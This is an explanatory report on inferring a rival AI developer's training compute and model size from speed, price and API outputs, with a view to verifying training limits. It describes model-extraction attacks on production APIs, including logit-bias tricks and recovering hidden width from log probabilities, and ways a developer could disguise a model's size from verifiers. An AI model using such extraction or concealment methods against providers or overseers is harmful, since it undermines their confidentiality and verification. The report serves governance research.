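# Inferring a rival's training scale and capabilities from its released AI models

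## What a training limit caps and what a released model shows

A training limit caps what an AI developer may train. Developers could agree on one among themselves, or a government could impose it. The limit is usually set in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as individual additions and multiplications), because a model's training compute, the total number of these operations used to train it, is a rough guide to how capable it becomes. Developers who accept a limit will want to know whether their rivals keep to it. Inspectors in the rivals' data centres could find out directly. The indirect method is inference after release, in which outsiders use what they can observe of a model on sale to work out how its developer trained it.

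Suppose two developers agree in January not to train any model with more than 1e26 FLOP. In September, one of them releases a model much stronger than anything either has sold before, without disclosing its size. The other now has to judge whether its rival broke the agreement. The rival may have trained a model above the limit, or it may have found better training methods or cleaner data and stayed within it. In the second case, an accusation would wreck an agreement that both sides were keeping.

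The case is invented. As of early December 2026, no public agreement between rival laboratories limits what any of them may train. The nearest thing is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the signatories and the White House set dates for an external auditor, a board committee and internal controls. CNA's wire report, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), mentions no training limit.

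Part of the obstacle is legal, because a pact among competitors to slow down can look like a pact to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that such a pact would raise significant issues under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. Legislation could remove that problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines principles for such a law, but he calls the steps Anthropic has taken so far voluntary and unilateral. An Axios column from the same week, reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026), reported no new laws in the eleven weeks since his first essay on the subject.

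### How developers build and sell a model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often only pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict each next token in a very large body of text. Post-training is all the training that follows, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's latent capabilities and that later techniques mostly draw them out, though he grants that newer methods blur the boundary.

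A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model sends each token through only a few of its many internal blocks, so its active parameter count is much smaller than its total. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. The resulting model can be more capable than an outsider would expect from its own training compute.

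Some developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count. Closed models stay on the developer's servers, and customers send them prompts through an interface called an API, paying by the token. A rival studying a closed model has the same access as any other customer.

### The 6ND rule

For a language model of the usual design, a short formula gives the training compute:

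C = 6 × N × D

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, counting repeats. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, explains the reasoning in *Estimation*. To predict one token, the model makes a forward pass, in which each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction. This takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because each layer needs two calculations of similar size, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to find the change to its own parameters. The backward pass therefore adds 4 FLOP, for a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND.

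GPT-3, a dense model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. Its training compute is therefore C = 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3e23 FLOP. The limit in the invented case is about 300 times higher.

For an MoE model, N should count only the parameters active for each token. A model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, takes 6e24 FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens, far below the limit of 1e26. A rival who mistook the total count for the active one would get 1.2e26 and wrongly allege a breach.

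Even a correct estimate of N, the number of active parameters, is not enough to determine a model's training scale. With 1e26 FLOP, a developer could train a model with 1 trillion active parameters on about 17 trillion tokens, or one with 200 billion on about 83 trillion. A model's size affects its speed and price. The number of training tokens leaves much less evidence, and downloading an open-weight model's parameters does not reveal it either.

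Someone with access to the developer's records could skip the formula and count chips instead. Epoch AI does this for ImageGPT, an early image model for which OpenAI disclosed roughly 2,500 days of computing on one V100 chip. Epoch AI assumes that the training run achieved 30% of the chip's peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. Multiplying the achieved speed by the 2,500 days, at 86,400 seconds each, gives 8.1e21 FLOP. An auditor could do this calculation for a model that no outsider has seen, but a rival usually lacks the chip count.

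Both methods leave open what the total should include. In its database, Epoch AI adds the compute of any pretrained base model to that of the model built on it, but records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. When it counts models above a threshold, it treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. The parties to a training limit would have to settle these questions in advance. If the limit covered only pretraining, a developer could apply any amount of reinforcement learning to an existing base model and release a much stronger model without violating it.

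### One run, a year's computing, or capability

The limit discussed so far is a cap on the compute of a single training run. This is the easiest kind of limit to write down, and the 6ND rule fits it. Its known weakness is algorithmic progress, since better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. A cap on FLOP slows this progress only indirectly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who doubts compute as a yardstick because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency gains rather than more compute.

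A limit could instead apply to all the compute a developer uses over a period, across all its runs and experiments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a version in which each company would report how it divides its compute, an independent auditor would verify the report, and a cap would limit the share that goes to research on more capable models. The paper uses a cap of 15% as an example. In its sample disclosure, that research takes 64% of compute before the cap.

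The argument for capping total training rather than single runs is that progress continues between big runs. Anthropic recently delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that such a delay, if other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. This estimate comes from his group's forecasting model, which he thinks slightly understates the effect, so it is weak evidence for the exact number, but it is plausible that delaying one run slows progress only a little.

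The remaining option is to cap capability itself, which OpenAI has lately argued for. Pachocki proposes common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token of text it has not seen in training, where lower is better. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model that began to produce new results in mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they called for evolving limits on how smart AI systems become relative to people. Neither they nor Pachocki say where the first limit should lie.

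A released model gives direct evidence of capability, because a rival can buy access and test it, but only indirect evidence of the compute used in the run that produced it. It gives almost no evidence of the developer's total compute over a year, since abandoned runs, small experiments and models kept in-house leave no trace in the product that an outsider could detect. For this reason, Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly all restrictions on a developer's inputs need audited reports, because a cheating developer would otherwise do the forbidden work on compute that nobody monitors.

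Perplexity measures capability, but a rival could hardly check it from outside. Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's internal codebase, which competitors do not have, and he concedes that developers use different test sets and training data. API customers also normally get the post-trained model, while the proposal concerns the base model. And reasoning step by step before answering greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. A rival could check a limit far more easily if it were stated in scores on public tests.

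### From an observation to an accusation

For a cap on a single training run, the main concern from here on, the inference has four steps. The rival observes something about the released model, such as how fast it produces text or the price of a million tokens. From that it estimates the model's size. It combines the size with a guess at the number of training tokens to estimate training compute. Then it compares the estimate with the limit and decides whether to call it a breach.

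Every step of the estimate introduces error, and the errors multiply. Suppose the observed speed suggests 300 billion active parameters, and the rival guesses 40 trillion training tokens. The 6ND rule gives 7.2e25 FLOP, which is under the limit. If the true figures are both 50% higher, at 450 billion and 60 trillion, the real total is 1.6e26 and the developer is in breach. Errors of the same proportion in the other direction put the total at 3.2e25, well under the limit. These would be small errors for this field. Epoch AI's own confidence labels range from a factor of 3 either way to a factor of 31.

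The inference doesn't always require every step. A developer can estimate compute directly from a benchmark score, without estimating the model's size, and can take a figure for any stage from a leaked document. Unlike the estimates, the final decision depends on how sure the developer wants to be before accusing a rival, and on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

All of these inferences require something to observe. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) acknowledges that its database leaves out models their developers never revealed and includes others only some time after training. Strong unreleased models do exist. According to the column that Ya Libnan reprinted, Anthropic disclosed on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had found a new, though so far impractical, attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Outsiders know of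 those models because Anthropic chose to disclose them. If it had trained one of them in breach of an agreement and said nothing, its rivals would have had no answers to study and no price to compare.

The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 1e25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks", and outsiders have already tried to work out which models exceed it. Exceeding the threshold triggers duties and is not forbidden, but checking a training limit would involve the same problem. In a count from about mid-2025, Epoch AI judged 33 publicly disclosed models to be over the threshold. It rated only nine of those estimates as high-precision, mostly where it had parameter and token counts to put into the formula. For eight others, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave no figure and inferred that they were over the threshold from the model's performance and the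 developer's computing resources. Another 22 models were probably under the threshold, but Epoch AI could not confidently rule out that they were over it.

The invented limit of 1e26 would also be out of date. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 exceeded it in February 2025, and in May of that year it projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027. A pact signed now would need a higher limit, and developers publish fewer of the figures that made those nine estimates precise for models trained at that scale.

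## Estimating model size from speed and price

Speed and price are the easiest things to observe about a closed model. An outsider can buy access, count the tokens that arrive each second and look up the public price. Speed and price both depend on the number of parameters, but also on the developer's chips, software and commercial plans, which the outsider can't see.

### Why a larger model is slower and dearer

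To write a token, a chip must read the model's parameters from its memory and do about 2 FLOP with each one. Meta's Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, fills 16 GB at the usual 2 bytes per parameter. Nvidia's H100 chip reads 3.3 terabytes a second, so one pass through the parameters takes almost 5 milliseconds, which caps the model at about 206 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token takes only 16 microseconds.

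Reading the parameters takes 300 times as long as the arithmetic, so a provider reads them once for a whole batch of customers. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, a million tokens would cost $2.70 with one customer and less than a cent with 300. Real services don't come close to the second figure, but *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test by Zhuang and colleagues in which cost fell by a factor of 2.6 as simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48.

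A model twice as large requires reading twice as much weight data from memory and doing twice the arithmetic, so on a single chip it would run at half the speed and cost twice as much per token. Providers recover some of the speed by splitting the model across several chips, each of which reads only its share. The chips must then exchange results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes time however little data they send.

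### Epoch AI's inference model

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, turned these considerations into a general calculation of how fast and how cheaply a provider can serve a model of known design. As Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* explains, it divides the time for each token into four parts:

- arithmetic time, in which the chips multiply and add;
- memory time, in which they load parameters and other data from memory;
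- network time, which depends on how much data the chips send one another;
- fixed latency, the delay in starting each operation. On a machine with H100 chips, one common kind of exchange takes 30 microseconds even if the chips share a single byte.

A chip can load data while it calculates, so only the longer of those two times counts. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, adds the rest to it:

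time per token = fixed latency + network time + max(memory time, arithmetic time)

A program then tries many combinations of chip count, batch size and ways of dividing the model, and works out the speed and cost of each. It keeps a set-up only if no other is both faster and cheaper. The remaining set-ups form a curve, called a Pareto frontier, that gives the lowest cost at each speed. For Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, one point on the curve is 35 tokens a second at $6.54 per million tokens, with 31 chips serving 80 requests at once.

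An outsider sees only the combination of speed and price that a provider has chosen. To model that choice, Erdil assumes that a token's value to customers rises with some power of its speed. A power of about 3 fitted the speeds and prices on the market in 2024, which would mean that customers pay eight times as much for tokens that arrive twice as fast.

The full calculation needs details that developers of closed models keep secret. Erdil also derives a rough law that needs far fewer. Suppose a dense model has L layers, its parameters take up M bytes, and n chips with memory bandwidth B share the work. Each layer requires about four exchanges between chips, and these get slower as the number of chips grows:

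time per token ≈ 8 microseconds × L × (√n − 1) + M / (n × B)

Adding chips raises the first term and lowers the second, so there is a number of chips at which the model runs fastest. At that number, the time per token is roughly proportional to L^(2/3) × (M/B)^(1/3). M is proportional to N, the number of parameters, and in practice larger models have more layers, with L growing roughly as N^(1/4). Substituting gives N^(1/6) × N^(1/3), or N^(1/2). The speed v therefore follows

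v ∝ B^(1/3) / √N

Token speed falls with the square root of the parameter count and rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth.

The law's predictions are more accurate than its assumptions would suggest. Google's best times for its PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Given the first time, the law predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. To test the effect of bandwidth, Erdil compares Nvidia's chips with those of Groq, which read memory at up to 80 TB/s. The law predicts that Groq's chips should be 2.9 times faster, the cube root of their bandwidth advantage, and Groq served models two to three times faster than the quickest provider using Nvidia chips. But Erdil warns against reading too much into these results, since the law leaves out several effects that seem to cancel out, and Epoch AI recommends it only for order-of-magnitude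 comparisons.

### Working back from speed

A rival wants the law the other way round. Solved for size, it becomes

N ∝ B^(2/3) / v²

If a known 70-billion-parameter model runs at 120 tokens a second and an unknown dense model runs at 60 on the same chips, the unknown model should have about 280 billion parameters. This estimate assumes that size is inversely proportional to the square of speed, so a small percentage error in the speed comparison causes about twice that percentage error in the estimated size.

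The largest routine source of error is speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass, which takes little longer than writing one token. The large model accepts or rejects each drafted token based on the probabilities both models assign it, and replaces the first rejected token with one of its own. The text has exactly the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written every token itself, so the answers contain no sign of the method. With four-token drafts and an 80% acceptance rate, each pass yields about three tokens on average.

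Erdil calculates that at that acceptance rate, Llama 3.1 405B runs twice as fast for the same cost per token. A rival who overlooked this would underestimate a model's size by a factor of four. In the example above, the unknown model would have 1.1 trillion parameters instead of 280 billion. Hardware matters less because of the cube root. Nvidia's newer chips read memory at about 8 TB/s, and a rival who assumed 3.3 TB/s would underestimate the size by a factor of about 1.8. Someone who made both mistakes would underestimate it by a factor of seven.

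Measuring speed takes care. Narayanan, Santhanam and colleagues, in *Cheaply Estimating Inference Efficiency Metrics for Autoregressive Transformer Models*, found that on dedicated chips the total time rises almost perfectly linearly with the number of output tokens. The slope gives the time per token, separate from the wait for the first one. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) uses this time per token to estimate a model's depth. On commercial APIs, however, heavy load made some models up to twice as slow. OpenAI's GPT-3 often ranked among the most efficient models when timed through its API, but it lost that position once Narayanan and colleagues put all the models on the same hardware and software, because its speed had come from OpenAI's service rather than from an especially efficient model. They could make this correction because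 they knew the architecture of every model they compared, and a rival doesn't have that information.

The same open-weight model can run at different speeds depending on who hosts it. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) recorded how such models performed at a range of hosting companies in late 2025. For DeepSeek-V3.2, they calculate that sending each request to a well-chosen host gave about 90% more tokens per second than the official service. Several of the researchers work for the company whose routing service supplied the data. A developer can also sell one model at two speeds. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 produces tokens up to 2.5 times faster, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*.

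Put through the inverted law, these differences lead to the following errors:

| What the rival overlooks | Effect on speed | Inferred size |
|---|---|---|
| Fast mode (*Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*) | up to 2.5 times faster | up to 6.3 times too small |
| Speculative decoding, 405 billion parameters (Erdil) | 2 times faster | 4 times too small |
| Choice of host (Li and colleagues) | 1.9 times faster | 3.6 times too small |
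| Speculative decoding, 70 billion parameters (Erdil) | 1.7 times faster | 2.8 times too small |
| Parameters stored in 4 bits instead of 16 (Erdil) | 1.5 times faster | 2.2 times too small |
| Heavy load (Narayanan and colleagues) | up to 2 times slower | up to 4 times too large |

Some of these errors cancel if the rival compares the unknown model with one that uses the same techniques. Erdil thinks that providers without speculative decoding struggle to compete with those that have it, so a rival should probably assume the unknown model uses it. The rival still has to guess how much it helps, because the speedup depends on how often the large model accepts the draft tokens.

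The law also applies only to dense models, and most of the largest open-weight models are now MoE models. In Erdil's calculation, efficient set-ups generate 116 tokens a second for DeepSeek-V3 and 107 for Llama 3 70B. An estimate that treated DeepSeek-V3 as dense would give it about 60 billion parameters, but it has 671 billion in total, with 37 billion active for each token. Cost separates the two models better, at $1.10 per million tokens for DeepSeek-V3 and $0.27 for Llama, which is a good reason to look at speed and price together.

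High speed is stronger evidence of a model's size than low speed, because a provider can slow down any model but cannot run a very large one faster than its chips allow. Erdil calculates that GPT-4, running on H100 chips with speculative decoding, could generate at most 106 tokens a second at any cost. A model that comfortably exceeds this on the same hardware is probably smaller than GPT-4. Speed is therefore better for setting an upper bound on size, but a rival who suspects a breach needs a lower bound. That has to come from other evidence, such as the texts a model has memorised, which Nikolić (2026) uses in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*.

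### The estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, December 2024), which argued that the leading models of the day were probably about a tenth of the size of GPT-4. Erdil assumed that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, a widely reported figure that OpenAI has not confirmed.

OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model, reached at most about 55 tokens a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. These differences alone suggested that GPT-4o was much smaller. To estimate its size, Erdil used an internal Epoch AI model to calculate speed-cost frontiers for GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it, assuming that an hour on one of Nvidia's H200 chips cost $3. He then looked for a version that OpenAI could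 comfortably serve at more than 100 tokens a second and sell at $10 with a plausible markup. That version was about an eighth of the size of GPT-4, or roughly 200 billion parameters.

Erdil wrote that the estimate "could easily be off by a factor of 2", which puts GPT-4o between 100 and 400 billion parameters. That range looks narrow for a 90% interval, though he did not offer it as one. The observed speed ranges from 100 to 150 tokens per second, which alone changes the estimated size by a factor of 2.25 under the inverted law. Uncertainty about markup, chips and speculative decoding would widen the range further.

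Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower and more expensive, at around 60 tokens a second and $15 per million tokens. Erdil thought that a very well optimised service running the original GPT-4 might just break even at that speed and price. Because Anthropic probably charged well above cost, he concluded that Sonnet was considerably smaller than GPT-4 and guessed 400 billion parameters. He also took into account that Sonnet hardly slowed down with prompts of 100,000 tokens. Applying the inverted law to the same speeds would make Sonnet three to six times the size of GPT-4o, instead of twice. Neither estimate is very reliable, since the two companies may have used different chips and chosen to offer different speeds.

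Later evidence is thin. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, pointed to a medical paper from Microsoft that lists sizes for several closed models. It gives 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o, the same as Erdil's figure, but only about 175 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, less than half of his. Microsoft was a close partner of OpenAI, so its researchers might have known GPT-4o's size, but they had no obvious way of knowing Sonnet's. The paper appeared in the same month as Erdil's article, and its figures could be public estimates like his. The agreement on GPT-4o is therefore mild support at best, and the Sonnet figure is almost no evidence.

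### Size from price alone

Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, tested how well price alone indicates model size. They used an April 2026 version of a list of about 276 models and compared parameter count with the price per million input tokens for models that had both figures. The points lie roughly along a straight line on logarithmic scales, so price approximately follows a power of size. The fit explains 46% of the variation overall, and separate fits by year explain 53% for 2024, 45% for 2025 and 58% for 2026.

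Price rises more slowly than size in every year, so it is easy to misjudge a model's size from its price. The published estimates imply that price scaled roughly with the cube root of size in 2025 and with the square root in 2026. Doubling the price therefore implies about eight times the parameters under the 2025 fit and about four times under the 2026 fit.

Claude Opus 4.6, at $5 per million input tokens, has an estimated 46 trillion parameters, with an interval from 14 to 150 trillion. The estimate for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 at $1.75, is 74 trillion. GPT-5.4 followed three months later at a higher price, $2.50, but its estimate is 11 trillion because it is based on the 2026 fit. The estimate for GPT-5.2 Pro, at $21, is about 145 quadrillion. Premoli and colleagues call that figure likely inaccurate and say the method works only within the price range of their data.

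The fit is unreliable even for models without extreme prices, because it can only use models whose size is public. Many of these are open-weight models, which competing hosts sell on thin margins. Erdil estimates that hosts of Llama models in 2024 charged less than twice what they paid for chips. Anthropic seems to charge far more relative to its costs. The LessWrong post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* puts its gross margin, the share of the price left after the cost of serving, at 83–89%. This figure rests on guessed model sizes, though it agrees with claims by the analysts SemiAnalysis. At that margin, Anthropic's price is six to nine times its cost, or at least three times what a Llama host would charge for the same model. The 2026 fit turns a threefold difference in price into a ninefold overestimate of size. *Or, did a chief scientist of an AI assistant startup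 conclusively show* reports that an estimate from memorised facts gave only about 5.3 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6, and argues that even that method's accuracy is overstated.

Subsidies distort the estimate in the other direction, because a developer that sells below cost to win customers makes its model look smaller than it is. The cost of serving a model can also fall without any change to the model itself. NVIDIA, which has a commercial interest in the claim, says that software updates made an open-weight model up to five times cheaper to serve within two months. A single model can also have several prices. AWS sells Claude Opus 4.8 in a standard tier, a cheaper tier for work that isn't urgent, and others with higher or guaranteed throughput.

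A rival can infer little about model size from a price change, as Anthropic's Opus models show. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Opus 4.5 cost a third as much as its predecessor, and Anthropic kept Opus 4.6 at the same $5 for input and $25 for output. Under the 2026 fit, that price cut implies a model nine times smaller, but the speeds suggest a much smaller change. Artificial Analysis' *Claude 4 Opus (Non-reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives 33 tokens a second for Anthropic's service of Claude 4 Opus, which sold at the older price. The equivalent page for the newer model, *Claude Opus 4.6 (Non-reasoning, High Effort) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, gives 42. By the inverted law, Opus 4.6 would be 1.6 times smaller. But a move from 3.3 to 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth would by itself raise speed by 34%, more than the observed gain, so the two models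 could equally well be the same size.

Anthropic still charged $25 for output from Opus 5, which ran at 52.8 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. In November, Dubach (2026) listed its successor, Opus 5.5, at $4 for input and $20 for output, and Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50. The 2026 fit would make Fable 5.1 six times the size of Opus 5.5. Fable 5.1 may be that much larger, or Anthropic may have found that customers with hard problems will pay more.

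### What a developer can change

A developer that expects rivals to make these estimates can distort them, sometimes at no cost. Speculative decoding, lower-precision parameters and newer chips all make a model look smaller, but honest developers also use them to save money, so a rival can't treat them as signs of concealment.

Buying extra speed with more chips is expensive. With speculative decoding and 8-bit parameters, Erdil's efficient set-up for Llama 3.1 405B uses 8 chips to serve 58 requests at once at 61 tokens a second each, for $1.31 per million tokens. The model can reach at most 122 tokens a second, which would make it look a quarter of its real size, but this takes 48 chips working on a single request. At $2 an hour for each chip, a million tokens would cost about $220.

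A developer could instead slow down its current model, so that a larger successor could run at the same speed without revealing its size. To hide a doubling in size, it would have to serve the current model about 30% slower. If customers value speed as much as Erdil's fit suggests, they would then pay only about a third as much per token.

Price is easier to manipulate than speed. If the guessed margins are right, Anthropic could halve its prices and still charge about three times what its models cost to serve. Under the 2026 fit, the models would then look a quarter as large. Extra sales would recover some of the lost revenue, and the change would look like an ordinary price cut to outsiders.

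## Reading a model's architecture from API responses

A developer can change a model's price overnight and its speed within limits, but the architecture is harder to disguise because part of it constrains the numbers the model outputs. A model's size depends mostly on its width and depth. The width, or hidden dimension, is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The depth is the number of layers that process this list in sequence. In 2024, two research groups worked out the width of closed models from API responses alone, and providers then restricted what their APIs return.

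### The softmax bottleneck

When a model is about to write a token, its last layer holds a list of numbers, h, as long as the model's width. The model multiplies h by a fixed matrix, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probabilities = softmax(W × h)

A model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its width. Llama 2 7B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so its 32,000 output scores all depend on the same 4,096 numbers and can't vary freely. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck.

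Take a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, A to E. Its last layer produces two numbers, x and y, and W turns them into the scores x, y, x + y, 2x − y and 3y − x. Three prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | x, y (hidden) | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Second | 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Third | 4, 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

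An outsider who sees only the scores can notice that the third row is the sum of the first two. Every further prompt would also give some mixture of those two rows. The five scores therefore vary in only two independent directions out of a possible five, so the width is 2. The same procedure works on a real model, where the outsider collects scores for more prompts until new ones stop adding directions, and then counts the directions.

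The collected scores form a matrix Q = W × H, where each column of H is the hidden list for one prompt. The rank of Q, its number of independent directions, can't exceed the width, and it equals the width if W and H both have full rank.

APIs return the logarithms of probabilities instead of scores. For any one prompt, the two differ by the same amount for every token, so subtracting the average removes the difference. Rounding causes more trouble because its tiny errors create false directions. Researchers therefore compute singular values, which measure how much the data vary in each direction, and look for the point where the values drop sharply.

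Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested this on six open models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* and got the width right to within 1 for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of the nominal 768 because the model's final lists vary in only 757 directions.

### From width and depth to size

In the classic dense design, each layer has four square attention matrices, with width² parameters each, and two feed-forward matrices with 4 × width² each. That makes 12 × width² per layer, so

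N ≈ 12 × layers × width²

The factor varies with the design. *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs* (Erdil, 2024) uses 10. The default proportions in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* give 13, and that paper's formula also counts the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the simple rule gives 6.4 billion parameters and the fuller formula gives the correct 8.0 billion.

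Developers usually make wider models deeper too, so width alone can give a rougher estimate of the parameter count. The dense models in that paper with a width of 4,096 have 7.3 to 9.7 billion parameters, and those with a width of 2,048 have 1.2 to 3.1 billion.

For MoE models, the rule can greatly underestimate the total parameter count. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it gives 2.4 billion, less than a twelfth of the real total. Width and depth don't show how many feed-forward blocks, or experts, each layer has. OLMo-2-1B and OLMoE-1B-7B both have 16 layers and a width of 2,048, but OLMo-2-1B has 1.5 billion parameters and OLMoE-1B-7B has 6.9 billion. Each OLMoE layer has 64 experts and sends each token through 8 of them.

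Training compute depends on the active parameters, which the rule estimates more accurately. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 3.4 billion active parameters, and for all four MoE designs in the paper the rule's estimate is within about 40% of the active count. But this accuracy only reflects how developers happened to size their experts. A developer could greatly increase training compute by doubling the number of experts each token uses, without changing width or depth.

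### What the 2024 papers recovered

In early 2024, OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. Customers could also set a logit bias, an amount added to a chosen token's score. An outsider could use this bias to raise any token into the top five, read its log probability and correct for the bias. Repeating this for enough tokens and prompts gave the data needed to count directions.

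With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues did this for five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five results were exactly right but asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers also recovered the whole matrix W for ada ($4) and babbage ($12), up to a transformation that can't be determined from the outputs. They saw no obvious way to extend the method past the last layer, so the models' depth remained unknown.

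At the same time, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, applied nearly the same idea to another version of gpt-3.5-turbo, for under $1,000. They collected almost 6,000 outputs and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They nevertheless estimated the width at 4,096, reasoning that developers tend to choose powers of two and that faulty outputs could only raise the count. A width of 4,096 suggested about 7 billion active parameters, with possibly far more in total if the model was an MoE.

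That correction is open to doubt. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which isn't a power of two. The range Carlini and colleagues measured also includes 4,608, which is a multiple of 128, like many real widths. If the width was 4,608 and the depth grew in proportion, the model would have about 40% more parameters than they inferred. They had exact widths for two related models but could not publish them, and those numbers might have settled the question.

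### How providers responded

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user on OpenAI's developer forum reported that since 3 March, logit bias still influenced which tokens the model chose but no longer changed the log probabilities that the API returned. Customers could therefore no longer use it to read the log probability of an unlikely token. OpenAI still documents the logit bias setting.

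The method still works after the change, but it costs more. Using only logit bias, an outsider can find each token's score by searching for the exact bias that makes the token the model's first choice. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the outputs of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo this way would cost about $16,000, compared with $410 to $2,724 when log probabilities were available.

A developer could also falsify the result. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding columns to W and feeding them random noise, which was too weak to affect the answers noticeably but strong enough to look like real directions. This trick only makes a model look wider, but a developer hiding a breach would want it to look narrower. That would require passing the final list through a narrower layer, which would restrict what the model can express.

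### NightVision

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, published in July 2026 by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, introduces NightVision, which combines timing with the log probability of each token the model writes. NightVision assumes that the API returns only those log probabilities, so it doesn't need logit bias or a list of likely tokens.

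With such an API, each request reveals one entry in the table of scores. NightVision therefore sends each prompt many times, with the randomness of the output turned up, and records the results. The prompts are short strings of random characters, which make the next token hard to predict, so the model produces a wide range of tokens. NightVision then keeps a group of prompts and the common set, which is the tokens that appeared for every prompt in the group. This gives a complete table, in which it counts directions as before.

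The common set must contain more tokens than the width, or the count will be too low. The singular values also decline gradually instead of dropping sharply, so the estimate relies on a rule for finding a bend in a curve. For Llama 3.1 8B, even the largest budget was too small, and the search covered only 1,655 to 3,077, below the true width of 4,096. The method then gives only a lower bound on the width.

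To estimate depth, NightVision measures the time to first token, the wait between sending a prompt and receiving the first token of the answer. During this wait the model processes the whole prompt. In standard attention it compares each token with every earlier one, so for very long prompts the time grows with the square of the prompt length ℓ:

time to first token ≈ β × layers × width × ℓ² + α

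The method fits β and α to models with known architectures. It then uses the unknown model's estimated width to solve for its depth, and calculates the parameter count with the dense formula.

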